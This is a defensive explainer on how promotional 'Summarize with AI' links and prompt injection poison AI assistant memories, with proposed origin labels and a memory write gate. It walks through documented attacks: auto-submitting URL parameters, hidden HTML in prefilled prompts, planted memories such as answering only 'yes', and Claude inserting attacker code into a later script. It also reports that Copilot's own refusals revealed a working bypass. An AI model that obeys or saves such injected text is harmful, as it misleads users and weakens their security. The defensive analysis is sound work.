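# How AI providers can stop assistant memories from being poisoned: controlling what is saved, spotting promoted sources across users, and warning users

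## How a link can change what an assistant remembers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity are chat products built on language models. Many assistants now have a memory, which is information about a user that they keep and use in later conversations. A memory might record that the user is vegetarian or wants short answers. It can also record which websites and companies the user trusts, and since 2025 some companies have been trying to write such entries themselves. They put a button on their web pages, often labelled "Summarize with AI". The button's link opens the visitor's assistant and supplies a prompt to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source.

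This is a case of memory poisoning, which means getting an assistant to save an instruction or claim that serves an outsider and that the user did not choose. Microsoft's security researchers published the main study of the practice in February 2026, and the company calls the commercial variety AI Recommendation Poisoning. Memory poisoning usually begins with a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT security company Conscia, says the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a fact or instruction planted in memory may come back weeks later, in a conversation that the attacker has nothing to do with (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

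### What assistants save, and when

A memory write is any event that adds to or changes memory. Some writes are requested by the user and others are made on the system's own initiative. ChatGPT started with the first kind and now uses both. When OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024, the model wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a coming trip. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process added in April 2025, also called dreaming, that goes through a user's chat history and works out what to keep without an explicit request. The version that OpenAI began to roll out in June 2026 is based on this process and also updates entries over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one.

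Other providers have similar arrangements. Microsoft 365 Copilot stores details that the user asked it to remember separately from inferences it has drawn from earlier chats, and a user who wants to remove something completely has to remove it from both. Anthropic's Claude generates memory from a user's chats, and this feature is on by default for individual plans.

Users can inspect much of this, but not all of it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary may leave out details ChatGPT can draw on, and that the list of sources under a personalised answer may not show every factor that shaped it. The page also says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search. OpenAI's examples, location and diet, are harmless, but a remembered preference for one website could presumably shape searches in the same way, and so affect which pages the assistant reads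 before it answers.

### From a button to a recommendation

Suppose Maren, who runs a small bakery, is reading a blog post about payroll on the website of Tallowmere, a fictional accounting software company. Above the post is a "Summarize with AI" button. The button links to her assistant's web address, with a question mark and a few sentences of text added to the end. Those sentences are a prefilled prompt, which appears in the assistant's input box when someone opens the link. Most major assistants accept prefilled prompts.

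When Maren clicks the link, a new tab opens on her assistant, where she is already logged in. The input box contains a request to summarize the blog post, followed by a request to remember Tallowmere as a trusted source on small-business accounting. Depending on the product, she then presses send or the page auto-submits the prompt. Either way, the model receives the text in the same place as everything Maren types herself. It writes a decent summary and saves a note that the user considers Tallowmere a trusted source for accounting questions.

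That entry is wrong because it records a request from Tallowmere's web team as Maren's own preference. Even if the assistant saves nothing at the time, the sentence about Tallowmere stays in her chat history in a message under her name, and a background process that reads the history later could infer the same false preference. Nobody outside the providers seems to know how often that happens.

Five weeks later Maren asks which payroll software would suit a shop with nine employees. She does not mention Tallowmere and has forgotten the button. The assistant adds the saved line to the model's context along with her question, then ranks Tallowmere above two competitors and gives a sensible-sounding reason for the order. Every sentence in the answer may be true, and Tallowmere may even be a reasonable choice, but Maren takes the ranking for the assistant's own comparison and has no particular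 reason to suspect that part of it is an advertisement.

Microsoft demonstrated how a link can plant a memory, using a fictional site called productivityhub. Its screenshots show the button, the prefilled prompt, and the resulting entry in the assistant's stored memories, which lists the site as a trusted source. They don't show the entry affecting a later answer. Microsoft illustrates that step with a hypothetical chief financial officer who commits millions to a cloud vendor because of a poisoned recommendation. The company says this "isn't a thought experiment". It did observe real attempts to poison memories, but an outcome like the one it describes has yet to be shown.

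### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses found in email traffic, looking for prefilled prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. They found about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, business software, marketing and recipe sites. Microsoft also published a keyword search that other organisations can use to look for such links. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, misstates the number of companies as over 50.

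All 31 companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. One sold security products. The typical prompt was mild, combining a request for a summary with a request to treat the site as an authority on its subject from then on. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to save in memory, including product features and selling points. One prompt promoted a domain that people could easily confuse with a well-known website. Several concerned health advice or financial services, where a biased answer does more harm than it would on a subject like recipes.

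Microsoft also reports that every prompt contained wording meant to make its effect last, such as "remember" or "in future conversations". This is unsurprising, because the researchers were collecting attempts to influence memory and would probably not have counted a prompt without such wording. A button on a web page appears in email traffic only if somebody emails the link, so the number of companies using such prompts on the open web is probably well above 31, though nobody knows by how much.

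A larger gap is that Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many memories the assistants saved, or how much later answers changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The study is good evidence that ordinary companies are trying this, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they succeed.

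Independent tests give some indirect evidence on the two steps that Microsoft did not measure. The closest test is in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), a paper on what it calls sleeper memory poisoning. The attack puts the text to be remembered into outside content that the assistant reads. *Hidden in Memory* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini saved such text to memory, under different ways of managing memory, and that the planted entries could influence later behaviour when a conversation made them relevant. Both steps are therefore possible in commercial products, at least with content that researchers designed for the purpose.

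*MemoryDojo* (November 2026), a benchmark for agents (systems in which a language model can also use tools), shows that a planted memory can persist across sessions. In one example, an instruction injected through an email was saved to the memory of an agent built on the Letta framework during the first session. The entry was still there before session 20, first in the list of memories supplied to the model, because Letta always shows the model that part of its store. The benchmark also shows that a planted entry can reach the model even when a memory search does not select it. In another memory system, Memora, a search returned 12 facts, none of them poisoned, but the system then added 7 earlier episodes linked to those facts, and one of these contained the poison.

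Nobody seems to have published a test of the link route that uses a realistic promotional prompt, counts the memories saved and compares later answers with and without them. Assistants would probably comply at least as readily as they do with requests in outside content, because the request arrives in the user's own message and doesn't look dangerous. This is a guess, though, and providers have had since at least February 2026 to change how their products respond.

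### The tools, and the case for them

Companies do not have to write these links by hand, because the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt has supplied a free link generator and a plugin for the publishing system WordPress. He originated the method, which is called CiteMET (for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable"). Yesilyurt (2025) presented it in June 2025 as "SEO for AI memory" in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the practice of getting web pages to rank well in search results. According to the generator's page, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, the method "builds your brand's presence in AI memory".

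The marketing company LLMrefs also offers a software package called citemet. A developer gives it a page address, a brand name and a prompt template, and it returns finished links for ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Grok, Claude and several others. Microsoft traced the trend it had observed to tools of this kind and said that creating such links is now as easy as installing a plugin.

The makers regard all this as ordinary marketing. Berry (2025), in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, compares the buttons to social media sharing buttons, arguing that readers choose to click and get a useful summary or discussion of the page. Yesilyurt argues that every website in a search index already feeds the models, and that the buttons only let the site's owner guide how the content enters. He openly gives the example of an online shop that runs a campaign before Black Friday to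 get customers to click, so that their assistants already have the brand in memory when they start asking what to buy.

The fullest defence of these buttons comes from Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. He agrees with Microsoft that hidden instructions are deceptive and says site owners should avoid them. But he argues that most buttons are much closer to a bookmark than to an attack, because the user can read the prompt in the input box and edit or ignore it. He adds that any resulting memory belongs to one user and doesn't affect search rankings or anyone else's assistant.

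Markee also has usage figures from one large food blog, Leite's Culinaria, that bear on whether to block such links altogether. Readers there clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to scale a recipe, 1,531 times for dietary changes and 745 times for a summary. People evidently like prefilled prompts that do something for them. His figures are much weaker evidence that the buttons win traffic. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next, but the site had introduced on-page summaries at the same time as the buttons, and it had no comparison group. On a recipe page with buttons and no summary, clicks from search fell by 17%. Markee concludes that there is no evidence that the buttons improve rankings or citations at scale, and none of his figures isolates the effect of a saved memory.

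The defenders disagree about whether the buttons could affect future models. Berry suggests that conversations may end up in training data, which could build a widely shared brand into those models. Markee says that the buttons do not retrain models or affect training data. OpenAI says it may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when a personal user leaves the relevant setting on, so Berry's mechanism is possible, but he offers no measurement of it.

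The defence fails on consent. Markee's example of a good, transparent prompt, from a recipe for air-fried cod, asks for a summary and then asks the assistant to associate the site with expertise in such recipes for future reference. That is nearly the same request as the ones in Microsoft's collection, but Markee counts it as the user's choice because the user could have read it. When a button is labelled as a summary, the label describes only about half of what the button does. Some users will read the rest in the input box before they press send, but most probably won't, and with auto-submit they can't. Someone who clicks a button labelled "Remember this site" has at least asked for roughly what they get. Some buttons don't involve memory at all. The one that Similarweb, a web analytics company, describes testing on its own blog, with credit to Yesilyurt, asks the assistant for a summary.

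Microsoft compares the practice to search spam and adware. Like search spam, it manipulates an information system to make a site more prominent. Like adware, which people unknowingly install along with software they wanted and which then keeps showing them advertisements, it sits on the user's side, arrives without clear awareness or consent, and repeatedly promotes the same brand. Adware seems the better comparison because a planted memory sits in one person's account, where neither competitors nor the public can see it, whereas search spam has to compete in a shared index that the search engine can examine as a whole.

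In his list of mistakes to avoid, Berry advises against prompts that tell the assistant to ignore its previous instructions because, he says, the platforms detect and disregard them. If promoters follow this advice, defenders will face polite requests that a user might well have typed.

### Other routes, and a second kind of harm

Links are one of three routes by which an outsider's text can reach memory. When the user clicks the link, the text arrives as their own prompt. The second route is instructions to the assistant hidden in a web page, email or file that the user asks it to read. In the third, someone persuades the user to copy and paste a prompt, perhaps a handy template with a line about memory further down. Microsoft lists all three routes, and the promotional cases it found used links.

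The same promoter can use more than one method. In the second part of his guide, Yesilyurt reports that he has been adding a note addressed to AI systems at the end of his posts, so the message is in the page instead of the link. Researchers had already studied this kind of promotion. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on bias planted through social media posts, reviews an earlier attack called DrunkAgent, which promotes an item in a recommendation system by adding instructions to the item's description.

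That paper also divides such attacks into three parts: who writes the entry into memory, how the biased claim reaches that writer, and how the instruction to keep the claim reaches it. In Maren's case, the assistant writes the entry, and the claim and the instruction arrive in the same prompt, so a defence that examines the prompt can check both together. If the claim is in a web page and the instruction comes from somewhere else, a check on only one of them may find nothing wrong.

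Promotional memories are planted to bias the assistant's answers, so that it trusts, cites or recommends somebody. The other harm is unauthorised action. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a classification of memory attacks, gives the example of a web page with a line saying that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the second check at login. The agent saves this as a user preference and skips the step in every later session. In a variant, the planted text uses the user's later "yes" to an unrelated question as permission to save. The paper presents these as worked examples, not incidents, but *Hidden in Memory* also found that planted entries matter most where an agent's memories affect how it uses tools.

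The two harms are connected. Microsoft notes that many of the promoted websites have comment sections and forums. An assistant that has learned to treat such a site as authoritative may also trust whatever strangers post there, including another injection. A company that only wanted more citations can therefore unintentionally make its readers' assistants easier to attack, and may never find out.

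A source preference is a memory that instructs the assistant to trust, cite or recommend a particular website, company or product. In the promotional cases, the provider should aim to leave no user with a source preference that the user did not choose, regardless of the source's quality. If Maren tells her assistant to prefer Tallowmere, the assistant should remember that even if Tallowmere is a poor product. It should not keep a preference that a medical site added through a summary button, even if the site is excellent. The provider can still allow prefilled prompts, which readers of Leite's Culinaria used thousands of times to swap an ingredient. But it needs to know whether Maren or Tallowmere wrote the sentence that created the preference, and it often can't tell from the text alone.

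## Recognising that a link started the session

The sentence about Tallowmere reached Maren's assistant through the box she types in. Defences against prompt injection usually separate what the user writes from what the assistant reads in web pages, files and emails, and treat only the user's words as instructions. They therefore treat a prefilled prompt as the user's words, even though someone else wrote it. *Reprompt* (2026), a report from the data security company Varonis, describes how Microsoft's consumer Copilot processed a prompt from a link as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter.

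The remedy is an origin label, a record made when text arrives of the channel it came through. The usual channels are the user, a web page, a file, a tool and the assistant itself, and a prompt that arrives through a link needs its own label. If the provider labels the prompt "user", Tallowmere can have preferences saved as if Maren had stated them. If the provider labels it "web page", the assistant should ignore its instructions, so Maren doesn't get the summary she clicked for. With a separate label, the assistant can write the summary while the write gate, the check that decides whether to save a proposed memory, treats the request to remember as coming from someone other than Maren.

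A link-started session is a conversation whose first prompt came from a link and was not typed by the user. Recognising these sessions comes first because the evidence doesn't last. When the page opens, the provider's own code copies the text from the web address into the input box, so it can record the source at that moment with almost no extra work. After the user presses send, the provider can judge where an unrecorded prompt came from only by its wording.

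### Four ways to handle a prefilled prompt

Auto-submit suits people who use an assistant like a search engine. Hunner (2024) set up browser shortcuts to open a new chat in ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity by typing a short code and a question in the address bar. The browser puts the question into the assistant's web address, and auto-submit saves the user from having to press Enter again. But anyone else can publish a link that contains a question in the same way, and a single click then sends words the user has never seen.

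The second design, which Claude's website uses, puts the link's prompt in the input box and waits for the user to press send. This gives the user a chance to read the prompt, but that helps less if the box doesn't show all of it. *Claudy Day*, published in March 2026 by Oasis Security, which sells identity security, reports that certain HTML tags in a Claude link were invisible in the input box but still reached the model. Anthropic has fixed this. Other providers that prefill prompts should check that the box displays exactly the text the model receives.

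A third design, used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant for the terminal, also shows the user where the prompt came from. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, a link can fill the prompt box but never send the prompt, and a line below the box reads "Prompt from an external link" until the user sends or clears it. If the prompt is longer than 1,000 characters, the warning includes its length and an instruction to scroll through the full text, because a long prompt can push instructions off the screen. This is also the best of the four designs for a chat assistant. However, the notice disappears when the user sends the prompt, which is when the memory system starts to need the information, so the provider also has to store a label recording that the prompt came from a link.

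The provider can also refuse all prefilled prompts, but some users will miss them. Jeloudev (2025), in *Copilot Web App*, complained to Microsoft that Copilot had stopped putting text from the web address into the chat box, so people could no longer use it properly as their browser's search engine. OpenAI's own guide for small businesses includes prefilled links with prompts about spending and budgets.

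Refusing prefilled prompts also does little to stop promoters. *Concepts*, the documentation for a plugin that adds "Open in ChatGPT" buttons to websites, explains that when an assistant has no reliable prefill, the plugin copies the prompt to the user's clipboard and opens the assistant in a new tab, where the user pastes it. The provider then receives the same text with much less evidence of where it came from, so refusing prefilled prompts probably makes memory less safe overall.

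### What the browser reports about a link

The provider's page can detect that a prompt came from an address, but not who wrote it. Hunner's shortcut and Tallowmere's button can produce identical addresses. Sec-Fetch-Site partly solves this problem. It is one of the headers (short lines of information) that a browser sends with its request for a page. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a working draft from the body that sets web standards, defines it. The browser sets the value and scripts on a web page cannot alter it, so Tallowmere can't forge it. MDN's *Fetch metadata*, a reference for web developers, also explains this restriction. Chrome has sent the header since version 76, Firefox since version 90 and Safari since version 16.4.

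The header has four possible values. For an assistant at chat.assistant.example, they mean the following:

- **cross-site**: a page on a different site, such as Tallowmere's blog, started the request.
- **same-site**: a page under the same registered domain started it, such as help.assistant.example.
- **same-origin**: a page at chat.assistant.example itself started it.
- **none**: no website started it, because the user typed the address or opened a bookmark, for example.

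The value "none" does not prove that the user acted alone. In its draft, W3C suggests that servers may trust such requests because they represent the user's direct intent, but it also calls the rule for assigning this value "somewhat poorly-defined" and expects browsers to apply it differently.

Links in mail programs and other apps are the difficult case. Mozilla's 2021 bug report *Firefox 90 opens urls from third-party apps with Sec-Fetch-Site* records how Firefox came to handle them. Firefox 90 sent "cross-site" when another app opened a link. A user objected that no website was involved and that Chrome sent "none", and another participant said the change had broken an editing system whose servers refused all cross-site requests. One developer disagreed with switching to "none", pointing out that clicking a link in a chat app is no different from clicking the same link, in the same message,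 in a browser tab. Mozilla switched to "none" anyway in Firefox 92.

For the purposes of memory, the developer who objected was right. A promotional link opened from a desktop mail program produces the same value as a bookmark, even though a stranger may have written the prompt. The same link opened from a webmail site produces "cross-site". Microsoft found promotional prompts in email traffic, so this could well happen.

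| How the user opened the address | Value | Who may have written the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Button or link on another website, including webmail | cross-site | That website, or whoever posted or sent the link |
| Link on the provider's own pages | same-origin or same-site | The provider, or an outsider whose link appears there |
| Typed address, browser shortcut or bookmark | none | Usually the user |
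| Link in a mail program or another app | none | Anyone |

The second row also needs care. If an injected instruction makes the assistant print a link to its own prefill address in an answer, a click on that link counts as same-origin.

Redirects mostly don't help an attacker hide that a request came from a link on a website. If any address in the chain is on a different site from the final one, the browser sends "cross-site", even when the chain starts and ends at the provider. But a request that begins as "none" keeps that value through redirects. W3C chose this so that people can paste shortened links into the address bar, but a link in a mail program can therefore pass through a marketing company's tracking address and still arrive as "none".

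A provider should therefore use the header only to increase suspicion, never to reduce it. It should apply the link label to any text that came from an address, whatever the header's value, and store that value beside the label. This inconveniences people like Hunner. If he types "remember that I'm vegetarian" into his address bar, the provider will treat his own words as text from a link. That seems tolerable, since he can repeat the request in the chat.

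A related header, Sec-Fetch-User, indicates whether a user's action triggered the navigation. It doesn't help here, because Maren really did click the button.

Some link prompts never appear in a web request. *How to Bypass Issues with Long Draft Messages in ChatGPT URLs*, by vast cow, describes putting the prompt after a "#" in ChatGPT's address. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the server, so a server that searches incoming requests for prompts will not find it. Desktop apps raise a similar problem. When someone clicks a link made for Claude Code, the browser passes it to the operating system, which starts the program, so no request to the provider's website could carry the header. The provider should therefore attach the label in the code that fills the input box, in every version of the product.

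If a provider uses the header to choose between sending and waiting, W3C advises marking the affected pages as dependent on the header. Otherwise a cache could store the version made for a bookmark and serve it to someone who arrived from another site.

### Repairs that left a way in

ChatGPT used to run a prompt contained in a ChatGPT link as soon as the user opened it, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), an advisory from the security company Tenable. One of Tenable's examples asked ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that instruction in its memory. Tenable also notes that the prompt in the link can look harmless, because it may only ask for a summary of a page that contains the attacker's instructions.

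Tenable reported the problem on 15 April 2025. OpenAI released a fix to 1% of users a week later and to everyone by 30 April. On 6 May Tenable found that the problem was still there, and two days later OpenAI asked for ideas on how to fix it. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI replied that it had added protections that use the Sec-Fetch-Site header to guard against auto-submit.

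Tenable does not explain what the first fix missed or which header values the second one blocks. If ChatGPT still auto-submitted when the value was "none", a link opened from a mail program would submit its prompt. There is some evidence that ChatGPT does not auto-submit in that case. *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (eeriemyxi, 2026) offers a small browser script that presses send for the user, because ChatGPT fills in the box but deliberately does not send the message. Such a script would be most useful to people who start chats from the address bar, where the value is "none". However, this is one user's account, and Tenable's timeline lists no retest after OpenAI's reply.

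Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the usual prompt parameter (a named value in the web address) only filled in the prompt box in Copilot Personal, as it should. Adding a second, undocumented parameter made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded, and the prompt ran to completion even if the user closed the tab immediately.

Varonis found the second parameter by asking Copilot why prompts could not run automatically. Copilot's refusals explained which mechanisms Microsoft had disabled and named the one that still worked. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. It lists memory poisoning among the things an auto-run prompt could do, but the memory write it demonstrated came from a web page that Copilot summarized, not from the link itself.

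Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* reports a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude. The website waited for the user to press send, but the desktop app sent prompts from links immediately. The app also folded long messages, so a user who checked the chat afterwards would see only a harmless opening unless they clicked to expand it. Anthropic fixed the automatic sending in version 1.1.2321 of the app. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw, which suggests it wasn't hard to find.

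In the Copilot and Claude cases, the safe behaviour held on the path that everyone knew about and failed on another one. A provider's regression tests, which repeat an old fault after each change to the product to check that it has not returned, need to cover the other paths too. They should vary at least four things:

- **The client.** Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* documents links into three kinds of desktop session, and Anthropic has a separate page for its mobile app.
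- **The position and name of the prompt.** Claude's desktop links to coding sessions accept two names for the same parameter, and ChatGPT accepted text after the "#".
- **The other parameters.** ChatGPT links could also choose the model and trigger a web search. The list for testing should come from the code that reads addresses, because documentation would have missed the parameter in Copilot, and it should include parameters that the team believes it has disabled.
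- **The way the user opens the link.** This means testing another website, a mail program, a bookmark and a redirect.

Each test should confirm that nothing reaches the model before the user presses send, and that the message then carries the link label. Because even a long list may omit a parameter, it is safer to put the main check at the single point where the product sends a message. That check would block any text that came from an address unless the user had pressed send, so it would also cover parameters missing from the list.

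### How each assistant behaves now

Published accounts of current behaviour are patchy, and some come from users or plugin developers. Providers also change these features without announcing it, so the behaviour may have changed since the dates in the table.

| Assistant | What happens to a prompt in a link | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fills the box and waits | eeriemyxi, January 2026 |
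| Copilot Personal | Microsoft patched the auto-submit flaw; whether links still fill the box is unclear | Varonis, August 2026 |
| Claude, website | Fills the box and waits | Oasis Security, March 2026 |
| Claude, desktop app | Fills the box and waits | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Claude Code | Fills the box, warns and waits | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Grok, Perplexity | Accept a prompt; whether they also send it is unclear | *Concepts*, early 2026 |
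| Gemini | No documented way to prefill | *Concepts*, early 2026 |

Accounts differ on how Copilot handled prompts contained in links. In November 2025 Jeloudev found that the chat box stayed empty. In December 2025 Varonis reported the flaw in a version whose links filled the box, and its *Reprompt* report of January 2026 describes links whose prompts ran immediately. Microsoft may have been changing the feature in stages. Accounts of Claude also conflict. *Concepts* reports that prefilling on the website broke in October 2025, while Oasis Security describes it as working in March 2026.

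### How long the label should last

The shortest-lasting label would cover only the first turn, meaning the prompt from the link and the answer to it. Varonis's *Reprompt* attack shows how such a limit can fail. Copilot's safeguard against leaking personal data when it fetched a web page applied only to the first request. Varonis told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request got through. Varonis advises vendors to treat prefilled prompts as untrusted throughout the process, including repeated actions and follow-up requests.

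*PromptFiction* tests this more directly. The prompt in Oasis Security's link contained a request for a picture made of text characters and, further down, an instruction for Claude to follow whenever it wrote code later in the session. Nothing suspicious happened in the first turn. When the user then asked for a script that reads news feeds, Claude added the attacker's code to it. The user had asked for the script, so they had every reason to approve writing it. A link could also plant an instruction to save a memory later in the session.

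That experiment is also a reason not to drop the label when the user types something unrelated. A script for news feeds has nothing to do with a picture, yet the unrelated request set off the instruction. Changing the subject does not remove the earlier text from the model's context. The provider would also need a way to judge what counts as unrelated, probably another model, which could be wrong.

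Labelling the whole conversation is safer, but it loses useful information if it means distrusting everything in it. Suppose Maren starts a conversation from Tallowmere's button, keeps chatting for half an hour and mentions that she has hired a ninth employee. The assistant should be able to remember that, because it is her own information.

The provider can solve this by attaching the label to the text instead of to a period of time. The prompt from the link keeps its label for as long as the provider stores it, and the messages that Maren types carry the "user" label. The provider also marks the whole conversation as containing link text, in case the system can't work out which message a proposed memory came from. The labels have to stay with the messages in the stored chat history so that background processes like ChatGPT's can take them into account.

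The first difficulty with this rule is that users can edit the prompt before sending it. Maren might add "in three points" to the request for a summary and leave the sentence about Tallowmere alone, which doesn't show that she read or agreed with the rest. The page still has the original text, so it can compare the two versions, label her additions "user" and keep the link label on everything else. If she rewrites the sentence about Tallowmere to call it "one site I sometimes use", she has clearly read it, and her version can count as hers. If she empties the box and starts again, no link text is left to label. The comparison has to use the text that the model will receive, because *Claudy Day* showed that a user can't delete what the box doesn't display. A provider that finds this too complicated can keep the link label on the whole edited message.

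If Maren follows up by asking whether Tallowmere would work for a shop with nine employees, the question and the fact about her shop both come from her, but the question does not show that she trusts Tallowmere. A reply such as "sure" or "yes, remember that" is harder to attribute, because she typed it but its meaning depends on earlier text. If that text came from the link, the proposed memory should keep the link label until the provider has asked her about it separately.

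Text in the assistant's answers that it derives from a link should carry the link label too. If its summary repeats that Tallowmere is a trusted source and the system labels the summary "assistant", the label no longer shows that the claim came from a link. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, a report from November 2025, demonstrates a version of this. ChatGPT used a separate model to read web pages, and Tenable planted instructions that this model repeated at the end of its answer. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read the instructions as part of its own earlier output and followed them. Working out which text the assistant derived from a link is much harder than labelling the prompt.

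The label mostly fails when the user copies and pastes the prompt. The page can detect that Maren pasted something, but it generally cannot tell which website the text came from, and people often paste their own notes and emails. Website owners can already use this route, since the WordPress plugin *Share to AI* added buttons that copy a prompt to the clipboard. The provider can still record that the text was pasted. If a button also opens the assistant after copying the prompt, the browser reports a cross-site visit, and a few seconds later the user pastes a complete prompt into an empty chat. That sequence might justify checking a request to remember a source more closely, but it would also fit someone who clicked an ordinary link to the assistant and pasted in their own draft.

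## Deciding what may be saved according to where it came from

An origin label has no effect until the write gate uses it. The gate should be ordinary code that runs outside the model, because text from a link can influence any decision the model makes. Microsoft gives similar advice in its account of memory security in Microsoft 365, saying that deterministic systems should enforce the boundaries around memory and that a service should establish the user's intent and the source of the information before it saves anything.

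### Four paths into memory

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe four ways for content to enter an agent's memory: explicit instructions from the user, automatic summaries of conversations, observations of the agent's surroundings, and memories shared by other agents. For a consumer chat assistant the list looks a little different:

- **Explicit save.** A message asks the assistant to remember something, and the model calls its memory tool.
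- **Background extraction.** A process such as ChatGPT's dreaming picks out memories from stored conversations.
- **Recall of past chats.** The assistant searches old conversations and adds passages from them to the model's context.
- **Imported memories.** The user brings over a list of memories from another assistant.

Tallowmere's link is designed to trigger an explicit save, and a provider will probably guard that path first. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, checks whether each explicit write to memory matches what the user wanted. But refusing the explicit save achieves little if the background process later saves the same sentence from Maren's chat history.

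Recall is harder to control because it doesn't write anything, so a search of old chats can put Tallowmere's sentence back into the model's context without triggering the write gate. The code that assembles the context therefore has to apply the same rules and leave out text with the link label unless Maren is asking about that conversation. Summaries made to shorten a long conversation cause a similar problem. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents, a memory manager chooses what to store, which gives developers a place to put a gate, but a summariser has to process the whole conversation and loses track of sources as it does so.

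An imported list of memories usually has no labels showing where each one came from. If Maren's previous assistant saved a poisoned entry, it appears in the list as her preference, and the new provider can't check whether it is. However, she probably expects to look over her memories when she moves them, so the provider can show her any standing instructions and preferences for particular sources then and ask which to keep.

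### How the gate decides

The gate can handle every proposed memory in the same five steps:

1. The memory system proposes an entry and identifies the stored messages that support it.
2. The gate looks up the origin labels of those messages and gives the entry the least trusted one.
3. The gate classifies the entry as a fact about the user, a style preference, a source preference or a standing instruction.
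4. It looks up the origin and the kind in a decision table, then saves the entry, refuses it, holds it or asks the user.
5. It records the label, the supporting messages and the decision, so that later checks and clean-ups can use them.

The second step follows a rule from Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. They give each claim in a memory no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

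authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of each supporting source)

The only exception is an approval that the platform itself has recorded for that user and that purpose. The rule applies to each claim separately, which matters in a conversation that started with Tallowmere's button. The memory system might propose saving "runs a bakery with nine employees and trusts Tallowmere". The gate should split this entry and save only the part about the bakery, which Maren typed.

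The gate also has to check where the content came from, not just who sent the latest message. Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack, modelled on real research, in which an assistant reads a document with hidden instructions but does not act on them. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the instructions, and the assistant updates its memory. A gate that checked only the latest message would allow the write because that message came from the user.

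The first step is probably the weakest, because a model has to identify the supporting messages and can get them wrong. It might cite Maren's "thanks, that's useful" as support for the claim that she trusts Tallowmere. A provider can avoid this problem by letting the extraction process read only text labeled "user", so that it can't save Tallowmere's sentence. But the process then can't interpret a reply such as "yes, the second one" without the message it answers, so the assistant will miss some real preferences. That loss seems acceptable for source preferences and standing instructions. For facts and style, the provider could let the process read the whole conversation and rely on the citations.

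An entry with a correct source label can still misrepresent what the user said. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent's notes sometimes stated it more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) examines a related failure, in which an agent's memory includes a permission that the history doesn't support, for instance because the memory omits that somebody revoked it. If Maren types that she read something on Tallowmere's blog, an extraction process could plausibly turn this into "relies on Tallowmere for accounting advice". Storing source preferences as direct quotations from the user would make such errors easier to spot.

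### The decision table

"Has nine employees" is a fact about the user, and "wants short answers" is a style preference. A standing instruction tells the assistant to do something in future conversations, such as adding every invoice to a spreadsheet. When an entry fits two kinds, the gate should apply the stricter decision.

| Origin | Fact about the user | Style preference | Source preference | Standing instruction |
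|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Save | Save | Save if the user stated it; refuse if the system only inferred it | Save; ask if it weakens a security check |
| Link | Hold | Hold | Hold | Refuse |
| Web page or file | Hold; ask if the user requested the save | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Assistant's own summary, source unknown | Hold | Hold | Refuse | Refuse |

Nobody appears to have tested this table as a whole, and a provider might reasonably change some of the cells. The link row is more lenient than the web page row because users sometimes write the text in a link themselves, as with Hunner's browser shortcuts, while a web page almost never contains the reader's own words.

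Files are harder to classify by source. Maren might upload her supplier list and ask the assistant to remember it. She made the request, but she may not have written or even read every line of the file. The gate should show her the proposed entries and require her approval before saving them.

In the user row, the gate saves a source preference only if Maren stated it, because repeated questions about a source don't show that she prefers it. If she asks about Tallowmere three times in a week, she may only be trying to cancel her subscription. When Tallowmere's link started the conversation, the gate should also ask her before saving any preference for Tallowmere that she types, because the link may have led the assistant to suggest the words.

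The last row applies only when the system cannot trace the assistant's text to a source. If it can, the entry belongs in that source's row. The system should treat an entry with no label the same way it treats a web page.

Promoters will presumably try to disguise source preferences as something milder, such as the "fact" that the user does her accounts with Tallowmere. The table limits the damage from a wrong classification, because the gate also holds facts and style preferences that come from links.

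### The holding area

The holding area stores proposed memories and keeps them from affecting answers until a set condition is met. Until then, the assistant can't search them, the background process doesn't read them, and they don't enter the model's context. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) includes a similar measure called Provenance-Aware Quarantine, which isolates records written from sources marked as untrusted.

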